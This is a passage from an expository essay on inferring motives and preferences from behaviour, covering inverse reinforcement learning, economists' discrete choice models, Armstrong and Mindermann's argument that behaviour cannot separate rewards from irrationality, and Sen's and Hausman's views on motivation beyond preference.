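In one of their examples, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw this would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She should therefore make one of each, even though they are worth slightly less than two paperclips, because this tells the robot much more about her preferences.

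The approach requires the person to have an aim distinct from her behaviour. If her preference were just a record of her past choices, the robot could be uncertain only about what she might do next.

### From behaviour to a reward

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every IRL method needs a principle for choosing among them. Ng and Russell originally proposed the *maximum margin* principle, which is to choose a reward that makes the expert's policy better than every alternative by as wide a margin as possible. In 2006 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues required a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from what the expert did. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that these methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, whereas real people are inconsistent and sometimes choose poorly, and the observer's model always omits things they care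 about.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, allows for imperfect choices. The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it with Bayes' rule. This requires a model of how probable each action is under each reward function. The usual model makes the probability of action a proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where the temperature σ measures how random the choices are. Researchers call an agent that follows this softmax formula Boltzmann-rational.

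If the traveller wants to be in B, his better action has a Q of 10 and his worse one a Q of 9, so at a temperature of 1 he takes the better one with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Suppose he ends eight days out of ten in B, and the observer initially gives equal probability to three hypotheses: he wants to be in B, he wants equally strongly to be in A, or he doesn't care. After the ten days, the probabilities are about 86%, 0.2% and 14%. Real problems have too many possible rewards to list, so the algorithm draws a sample of them.

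Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method gives the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states, so the method already contained an assumption about people's motives.

*Maximum causal entropy IRL* is the version most closely connected to economics. Ziebart and colleagues published a first version in 2008 and the causal one in 2010. The method describes each step by a list of features, such as the length of a road or its speed limit, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The discounted total of a feature along the agent's path is its feature count. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had pointed out in 2004 that a policy with the same expected feature counts as the expert's must earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies can match the counts, so Ziebart's method selects the one with the highest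 causal entropy, which is the one whose actions are most random given what the agent knows at the time. The idea comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who recommended choosing the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond the data.

The solution to this problem turns out to be a softmax policy, and an algorithm can find the weights as follows:

1. Guess the weights θ, which give a reward r(s, a) for every step.
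2. Work backwards to find the values, using the "soft" Bellman equations Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] and V(s) = σ·log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). The second equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth approximation, which gets closer to the maximum as σ approaches 0.
3. Turn the values into a policy, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ).
4. Follow this policy forwards and calculate its expected feature counts.
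5. Subtract these from the observed counts. With σ set to 1, the difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which to change the weights to make the observed behaviour more probable. Raise the weight of any feature that the agent collects more of than predicted, lower the others, and repeat.

For the traveller, let the only feature be ending the day in B, and suppose that over a long period he does so on 80% of days. His discounted count is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. If the algorithm starts with a weight of 0 and adds a quarter of the gap each time, it proceeds like this:

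| Round | Weight on B | Predicted count | Gap from observed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.79 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 7.41 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 7.68 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 8.00 | 0 |

A weight of 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) reproduces his behaviour exactly.

### The economists' version

Economists had reached the same formula two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust published a study of how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. An optimal policy based on mileage alone would normally prescribe the same decision for every engine with the same mileage, but Zurcher's decisions varied. Rust assumed that Zurcher could see things that the records left out, and represented them by adding a random term ε(a) to the reward for each action. In the model, Zurcher knows these terms and always takes the best action,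 but his choices look random to an observer who doesn't know them.

Models of this kind are called dynamic discrete choice models. They yield the softmax formula if the hidden terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The traveller goes to B whenever θ + ε(B) is greater than ε(A). The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, so at a temperature of 1 the traveller goes to B with probability exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)), as in the table.

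Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the match is general. If the Gumbel terms have a mean of zero and a scale of 1, and entropy has a weight of 1 in the agent's objective, then the same reward function and discount factor produce the same values, the same policy and the same probabilities for every observable sequence of states and actions. Rawat and Rust call the two approaches "nearly isomorphic". The equivalence depends on the hidden terms being independent from one day to the next, which economists assume largely to keep the computation manageable. The assumption can be unrealistic, since a cold that keeps the traveller in A on Monday will probably keep him there on Tuesday too.

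### One formula, several explanations

The softmax formula fits the traveller perfectly, but it doesn't explain why he spends a fifth of his days in A. On Rust's interpretation, he has good reasons on those days that the observer can't see. In the entropy version, taken literally, he likes being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find this odd as economics, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Ramachandran and Amir's model treats the days in A as errors. (Ziebart's derivation can do without any of these explanations, because there the entropy can express the observer's caution and need not be a taste of the agent's.)

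These interpretations have different implications for what would be good for him. If a new rule sent him to B every day, with a reward of 1.39 a day, his discounted total reward would be 13.9.

| Why he sometimes ends the day in A | Value of his present behaviour | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the observer can't see | 16.1 | Loses 2.2 |
| A liking for randomness | 16.1 | Loses 2.2 |
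| Error | 11.1 | Gains 2.8 |

The days in B contribute 11.1 on every reading. The other 5.0 comes from the hidden reasons on one reading and from the pleasure of being unpredictable on another. If the days in A are mistakes, that 5.0 doesn't exist. The observer has the same data and the same fitted weight in all three cases, so can't tell whether the rule would help or harm him.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proposed another interpretation in 2015. Their agent has to use attention to learn which option is better, and attention carries a penalty measured by entropy. The best strategy again produces choices of the softmax form. If this is the traveller's situation, a free and accurate daily bulletin about the two towns should change his behaviour, whereas it should make no difference if he already knows his reasons, as Rust's model assumes. Matějka and McKay's model covers only a single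 choice, and Rawat and Rust note that a version for sequences of choices would have to track the agent's changing beliefs.

Kang shows that observed states and actions cannot distinguish the hidden-reasons model from the entropy model, so better data on the same choices wouldn't necessarily help. Bayesian IRL can make different predictions in some environments, because it calculates the value of each action as though the agent will make no mistakes afterwards. But the difference can be tiny in practice. Barnes and colleagues compared methods on car trips in a set of metropolitan areas, using the same type of reward function. Bayesian IRL predicted the driver's entire route in 49.9% of cases, maximum entropy IRL in 50.1%, and a maximum-margin method in 46.8%. Allowing for randomness clearly improved the predictions, but the two accounts of its source did about equally well.

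### Taxis, maps, cars and schools

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They inferred a reward from some of the trips and used it to predict routes on the others. On average, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, which Rawat and Rust incorrectly describe as predicting nearly 80% of paths. Always predicting the fastest route gave an overlap of about 72%, so most of the method's success came from the drivers' preference for saving time. The study supports the first sense of "capture", representation, and a modest form of the second, since the method predicted new trips by the same drivers on the same roads.

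The Google Maps study is far larger, and it reported relative gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In the worldwide driving test, the new model predicted the traveller's exact route 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed model that combined travel time with penalties. The trips came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some routes may reflect the app's earlier advice as well as the travellers' tastes. The new model's 360 million parameters are far fewer than a separate policy for every destination would need, but far more than a short list of likes and dislikes would.

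Such a flexible reward can also capture things that aren't preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists six possible explanations for a driver's apparent detour around a toll road. She may dislike paying, need to reach a school by a deadline, lack access to the right vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding traffic. A gap in the GPS record may also make it look as if she took a detour when she didn't. An unrestricted reward function can fit all six. Google's model therefore shows only that a learned reward can represent route choices and predict new trips on the existing roads. Tran and colleagues' review, which covers work up to August 2026, found only limited evidence that rewards learned from travel data predict responses to real interventions or carry over to other networks.

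The Danish car-tax model is designed to predict behaviour under new conditions. It covers how people buy, keep and trade cars, and it recalculates the market equilibrium under each tax rate. But its simulations show only what the recovered preferences imply. They don't test whether Danes would respond that way. The finding that most citizens would be better off also relies on the fourth sense, endorsement, because it assumes that satisfying people's recovered preferences is good for them.

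In a field experiment in Mexico, the government paid parents in randomly selected villages to keep their children in school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) used the experiment to test a structural model that they had fitted only to families in the villages without payments. Those families had never been offered a subsidy, but the wages their children could earn by leaving school varied, which provided some evidence of how parents weighed money against schooling. Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the villages that received the payments.

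This is much better evidence for the second sense than a good fit to past choices, because the data didn't include the policy. But it doesn't settle the third, because parents who weighed their children's future earnings could have responded to the payments in the same way as parents who followed a local custom about when a wage was too good to refuse.

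## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate motives from mistakes

Some of the Mexican parents may have chosen badly by their own standards. A couple who took their son out of school so he could earn a wage might have cared most about the money, or they might have cared more about his future and underestimated how much another year of school would help him. An observer who allows for mistakes has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour.

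Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can settle both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Anyone who wants to infer people's motives must therefore assume something about human rationality that behaviour can't confirm, though Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that people have motives.

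### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and habits, so a perfect optimiser and someone who always puts things off have different planners. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to infer the right pair from π.

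They make the observer's job as easy as they can by assuming that she knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so she can already predict everything the agent will do. The policy can cover the agent's response to every possible history, because a state can include everything that has happened so far.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. Perfect knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Some ambiguity about the reward remains even for perfectly rational agents, and observing them in enough different environments can remove much of it, but this doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner.

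In the last section, an observer became 86% confident after ten days that the traveller wanted to be in B, but only because she assumed that he was Boltzmann-rational. Suppose she keeps her three hypotheses (he wants B, he wants A, he doesn't care), drops that assumption and learns his whole policy. With two towns and two actions, there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of them to each of the three rewards, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Whichever reward he has, 16 of the 64 produce his policy. If she thinks every planner is equally likely whatever he wants, his policy has a probability of 16/64 = 1/4 under each hypothesis, so learning it doesn't change the probabilities she gives the three hypotheses.

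Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

No policy does fairly well under every possible reward function, so caution can't make up for not knowing the reward. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the highest value any policy could achieve minus the value this one achieves. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, some reward function produces at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. They were studying machines with corrupted reward signals, but Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a machine that is trying to help a person whose reward it can't identify.

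The bound follows from pairing each reward with its negative. Let V⁺ and V⁻ be the best and worst values under R, and let V be the value of the machine's policy. The policy's regret is V⁺ − V under R. Every value changes sign under −R, so its regret there is V − V⁻. The two regrets add up to V⁺ − V⁻, so at least one must be half that sum or more.

Suppose a helper decides where the traveller ends each day, and the traveller gets a reward of either 1 for B and −1 for A, or the reverse. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best total is 10 and the worst is −10. Always taking him to B has a regret of 0 in one case and 20 in the other. Tossing a coin every day has an expected regret of 10 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

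### Five accounts of a man who stays put

Now suppose the traveller is in A and always stays in whichever town he wakes up in. A friend might say that he wants to live in B but keeps putting off the move. If a day in B is worth 1 to him, he loses only 1 by waiting a day. If he puts off any move unless he would lose more than 2 by waiting a day, he will decide every morning to go tomorrow, so he will never leave A.

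The friend's account has four rivals:

| What he wants | How he chooses | Best outcome for him, starting in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each day that ends in B | Puts off moving unless a day's delay would cost more than 2 | Living in B |
| 1 for staying, 0 for moving | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Staying in A |
| −1 for staying, 0 for moving | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Moving every day |
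| Nothing: the reward is always 0 | Stays, whatever the reward | Anything |
| −1 for each day that ends in B | Applies the procrastinator's rule to the negative of his reward | Staying in A |

All five produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three "degenerate", and an observer can construct them for any agent. The greedy planner is paired with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner is paired with the negative of that reward, so the man hates everything he does and always picks the worst action. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, which can be set to zero.

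The last row reverses both halves of the friend's account. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of any planner p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the two changes of sign cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate accounts look contrived, so it is natural to appeal to Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has four steps:

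1. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any compatible pair into the policy. So no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than the policy's own.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is "ignore the reward and return this policy". For the greedy planner, it is "give 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise", with a simple loop to find the highest reward.
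3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few instructions of the shortest program that any compatible pair could have.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse. So the sensible pair and its opposite have almost the same length, however long that is.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair, that pair is the simplest. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as "apply p to R" and "change the sign" have short programs. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. The restriction seems mild, since a language with no short way to write a minus sign would be very unusual.

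Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. A penalty for running time counts against the greedy pair, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy does. (The greedy pair can avoid this disadvantage if planners can read the reward's program.) Limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

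Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A pair that captures people's biases must specify the size of every such effect. They also argue that behaviour doesn't determine what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's choices in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

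People still routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data. Attempts to learn people's biases from data also depend on such assumptions, for example that people are close to Boltzmann-rational.

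### Doing better than the person

In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

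The difficulty arises because the machine is meant to make better decisions than the person. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her, mistakes included. To improve on her decisions, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Predictive accuracy can't provide this, because an accurate model has to predict her mistakes as well as the behaviour worth keeping. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

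Existing error models are mostly simple, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions. Christiano accepts that these are good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a principled definition of the brain's goal would help, since the brain is most likely optimising something like reproductive success, which most people wouldn't want a machine to pursue for them. He suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question wasn't well defined. This doubt is more radical than Armstrong and Mindermann's, since they assume that there is a right reward to find.

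### How economists infer mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that choices can't reveal a person's well-being even if she never makes a mistake, because her well-being may depend on the options she has as well as on the one she takes. Suppose a woman takes candy whenever she is offered both candy and an apple, but would be happier if she were offered only the apple, with no candy to tempt her. She makes the same choices as someone who just likes candy more.

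An economist could offer her the chance to remove the candy beforehand. In a 2001 model of temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer assume that someone who turns down this offer can't be better off without the candy. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that she might turn it down because accepting would mean admitting that she is too weak to resist. No choice she makes could show whether that is her reason.

Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that a theory of perfectly rational choice can match any combination of behaviour and claims about well-being. They keep the planner perfectly rational and adjust the utility function. This is close to the reverse of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which holds the reward fixed and adjusts the planner until it fits.

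But Kőszegi and Rabin are much more optimistic. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they propose a method for inferring mistakes and preferences together:

1. Make a minimal assumption about what someone wants, so that her bets reveal her beliefs.
2. Compare these beliefs with the true probabilities.
3. If they differ, look for a general theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere.

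For example, suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on tails, which gives her a 0.45 chance of winning $1 if the next flip is tails, or on heads, which gives her a 0.55 chance if it is heads. She bets on tails. After six tails, she likewise accepts the lower chance to bet on heads. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must believe that a change is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that after six heads she would also rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and that after six tails she prefers the reverse. Each time, she assigns blueberries to the side she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. Her choices reveal this preference even though they don't make her more likely to get blueberries.

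Without the initial assumption that her liking for money doesn't depend on the coin, she might enjoy betting on a change, and her choice of fruit would reveal nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin call such tastes "wacky". The assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is very safe.

The method can extend to more serious cases. In a 2002 experiment, long-term heroin addicts stated how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered less than those who were craving one, although the future situation was the same for both. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they don't currently feel, and that teenagers who start smoking may make a similar mistake. The candy example is harder because a woman who wrongly expects to resist temptation and one who can't bear to admit weakness may make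 the same choices and be equally unhappy with them. Simple experiments therefore won't show which of them is making a mistake.

Economists also need to decide when to suspect mistakes. *How are preferences revealed* lists five circumstances in which people's choices are more likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between the present and the future. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) argues that studies which allow for imperfect choices have already proved useful for important economic questions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises the practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, because it assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology.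 If that criticism is right, there may be no fact about where the man who stays put would live if he didn't procrastinate.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in 2019 that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would also stop physicists from using Occam's razor. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as a planner applies its method to a reward. Anyone with a complete history of the universe could construct degenerate explanations of it. In one, the universe begins empty and its only law is that this exact history happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history, yet most people don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

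Kokotajlo also challenged the conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. If people's behaviour comes from something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might run the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so their programs would have to include the sensible pair plus extra code. A search for the shortest program would then find the sensible pair first. The complexity of human biases doesn't count against this, since any program for human behaviour has to reproduce them.

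Armstrong replied that the sensible pair contains more information than the behaviour, because it also implies which parts of the behaviour are biases. Anchoring is a bias, for example, but paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not. A program that produces both the behaviour and a list of the biases should be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless some simple rule extracts the list from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo thought this begged the question, and he has a point. If the sensible pair did have the shortest program, then finding the shortest program and reading off its parts would be such a rule, although no computer could carry it out in general.

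The conjecture remains open, but the result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair had the shortest program, its reverse would be only a couple of minus signs longer, and a small change in the programming language could make the reverse's program shorter. Such a small difference in length is a poor reason to believe that a man longs for B rather than dreads it.

Kokotajlo replied that the same trick works in physics, where anyone can take a good theory and add two changes that cancel each other out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, explains why this is less of a problem in physics. If two physical theories predict the same result for every possible observation, it makes no practical difference which is more probable, because people can use either one. The choice between accounts of someone's preferences can matter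 a great deal. The five accounts of the man in A all predict the same behaviour, but depending on which one it followed, a helper might take him to B, leave him alone or keep him on the bus for the rest of his life.

This also weakens Dietrich and List's comparison between preferences and electrons. A physicist can stay neutral about whether electrons exist, but someone who has to act on another person's reward function must decide whether that function or its negative is the right one.

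Occam's razor may not deserve so much trust. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends a role for simplicity, but notes that researchers' knowledge of a subject normally acts as a check on it. Scientists in every field therefore need assumptions beyond simplicity, and these can legitimately be normative. But while a bad assumption in physics tends to lead to a failed prediction eventually, a bad normative assumption may never do so, because the rival pairs all predict the same behaviour.

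### Looking inside the agent

The theorems cover only what an observer can learn from a policy. A motive, as defined at the start, is a state that causes choices, so the agent's internal workings should also be evidence of its motives. Armstrong and Mindermann agree and illustrate this with a game of poker.

Alice holds a pair of kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, which he is unlikely to have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

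If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. For a human Alice, the observer would have to establish what her brain states stand for, which is much harder.

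In everyday life, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would probably reveal her motive, but only because the observers already assume a lot about how humans pursue love and money. Offering the man in A a large sum to move to B does not help in principle, because his response is part of a larger policy that has degenerate pairs of its own. Asking him where he would like to live does not help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about his honesty and self-knowledge before she can use it.

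Unlike behaviour, evidence from inside the agent can bear directly on the planner. On the indifferent account, changing what the man wants would not change what he does. If a neuroscientist could identify a state that represents how attractive B is to him, and strengthening it made him take the bus, that would be evidence against the account. She would still need a theory of what the state represents, but she could test it by means other than watching him.

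### Weaker assumptions about rationality

IRL researchers have recently looked for assumptions weaker than near-perfect rationality but still strong enough to be useful. Krishnamurthy assumes, as Matějka and McKay do, that attention is costly. He derives a counterpart to Afriat's inequalities from an agent's choices in several environments. It yields a set of possible utility functions together with a set of possible attention costs, so the observer can estimate part of what looks like irrationality.

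In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. They assume either that her average regret shrinks towards zero over time or that her behaviour converges on an optimal Boltzmann policy. Under each assumption, they prove either that certain methods of inferring her reward have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

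Under either assumption an agent can start out badly, which is more realistic than expecting near-optimal choices from the first day. But both assumptions exclude mistakes that never go away. If the man in A wants to live in B and never moves, he loses 1 every day and his average regret never falls. An observer who assumes that his average regret must fall will conclude that he doesn't want to live in B, and nothing he does afterwards will correct her.

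## The view that motivation is more than preference

Some economists and philosophers think an observer could know exactly how someone ranks every option and still not know what motivates them. People act out of duty, affection, habit and much else, and a ranking records only the resulting order of the options.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interests. He described two ways concern for others affects behaviour. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is *sympathy*, because other people's suffering lowers your welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*.

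Sympathy fits easily into a theory of self-interest, since someone who enjoys her friend's happiness benefits from helping him. Commitment is harder to fit in, because it can lead a person to choose something she expects to be worse for her than another available option. An employee who works just as hard when nobody is checking may be acting from commitment.

Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed, so the second asks which one he would have taken. When the first boy says the small one, the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

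If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he likes to see his friend enjoy the bigger one, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple but would have taken the small one out of commitment to a rule about sharing. He would choose the small apple with either motive, so that choice wouldn't show which one he had. But if his friend disliked apples, a sympathetic boy would take the large one, while a boy following the rule might still leave it.

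*Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single preference ordering with a richer structure that includes *metarankings*, which are rankings of preference rankings. A smoker who wishes he didn't enjoy smoking prefers having a cigarette to not having one, but he would rather have the opposite preference. His cigarette purchases reveal only the first of these preferences. Paying for hypnosis to quit might be evidence of the second, but he might also do that to please his wife.

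### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, criticised the consistency axioms themselves. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

His best-known example is a dinner guest who would like an apple. He takes one if there are two left in the bowl, but politely takes nothing if there is only one.

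| What he can have | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or apple 1 | Nothing |
| Nothing, apple 1 or apple 2 | Apple 1 |

Adding an apple that the guest doesn't take has reversed his choice. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no utility function over the three options can fit both choices, since the first requires u(nothing) > u(apple 1) and the second requires the opposite. Yet the guest has made no mistake, because he wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one.

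Sen points out that two choices, unlike two statements, can contradict each other only given some view of what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. His behaviour would make no sense if he cared only about his hunger, but it does if he also wants to be polite.

The same pattern can have a different explanation. In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about his host from the offer, while his manners and his taste for tea are unchanged.

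Economists can restore consistency by including the menu in the description of each outcome. If "taking an apple and leaving another" has a utility of 2, "taking nothing" 1 and "taking the last apple" 0, the guest maximises utility in both cases. This seems reasonable, since taking the last apple is a different act from his point of view. But the new ranking contains a comparison that no choice could reveal, because "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" can never be on the same menu.

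The repair also becomes empty if it has no limits. If an economist includes the full menu in the description of every option, no option appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. Assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the person picks from each menu, and 0 to everything else, then fits any behaviour, even picking by rolling dice.

IRL has the same difficulty with time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that ordinary reward functions can't easily express a wish to keep a promise. Suppose the traveller promised on Monday to spend Friday in A. If the state records only which town he is in, ending Friday in A earns the same reward whether he promised or not. An observer can fix this by adding the promise to the state. She could also let utility depend on the whole history, but without other constraints this allows degenerate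 accounts like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which the traveller wants to do exactly what he did.

So economists need a rule about which differences between outcomes count. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Leaving an apple for someone else would count, but the colour of the bowl normally wouldn't. The rule is sensible, but anyone applying it has to judge what people can have reason to care about. That judgement doesn't come from the choices themselves, which supports Sen's main claim.

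### Preferences that include everything

Hausman agrees with Sen that choices don't define preferences, but he thinks economists need only one concept of preference. He takes a preference to be a *total* comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything that influences the agent's choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Jill can rank her options by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would help her uncle, but both rankings are partial. Her total ranking combines them with her duties, habits and even whims.

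On this account, people who act on a commitment are still acting on their preferences. The employee who works hard when nobody is checking prefers to do so, even though it leaves her worse off, and Hausman sees no contradiction in that. He has a good reason for treating preferences as total. Economists explain choices by beliefs, preferences and constraints, and if preferences left out moral commitments, these three wouldn't determine what people choose.

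But even on this reply, a total ranking gives only the result of weighing a person's motives, so it can leave the motives themselves unidentified. Dietrich and List's dinner guest, for example, could have the same ranking at the table whether he follows a rule of manners or wants the host's approval. If the host leaves the room, a guest who follows the rule will still refuse the last apple, while one who wants approval may take it.

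Hausman can answer that eating the last apple unobserved is a different outcome from eating it in front of the host. He holds that the objects of preference are, strictly speaking, complete states of the world. A ranking of all such states would determine whether each guest would eat the apple when alone. But no observer could recover this ranking from choices alone, because a complete state of the world never occurs twice. To predict what a guest will do when the host leaves, the observer has to know why the guest refused the apple.

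Hausman accepts much of this. He regards total rankings as an idealisation that works when the alternatives are few and the context is stable, but as a poor tool for understanding how people deliberate. He also wants economists to say more about where preferences come from.

Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, doubts that beliefs and preferences are enough to determine a choice. Hausman had written that choices can reveal preferences without much difficulty if the agent's beliefs are known. Berneman imagines an investor who wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will earn more than an equally risky mutual fund. She buys the mutual fund anyway, because she makes a mistake or an emotion takes over at the last moment. An observer who knew her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns.

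Hausman could include the emotion in the agent's total evaluation, but then that evaluation would contain an influence she might not recognise as a reason. If he leaves it out, her preferences no longer determine her choice. The slip is even harder to include, since she never meant to buy the mutual fund.

Berneman also quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson on a man who has good reasons to kill his father, and does kill him, but not for those reasons. Oedipus, for example, didn't know that the man he killed was his father. Someone can have a motive for an action and do it without the motive causing the action, so even a correct preference ranking that matches a person's behaviour needn't explain it.

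### The values behind a ranking

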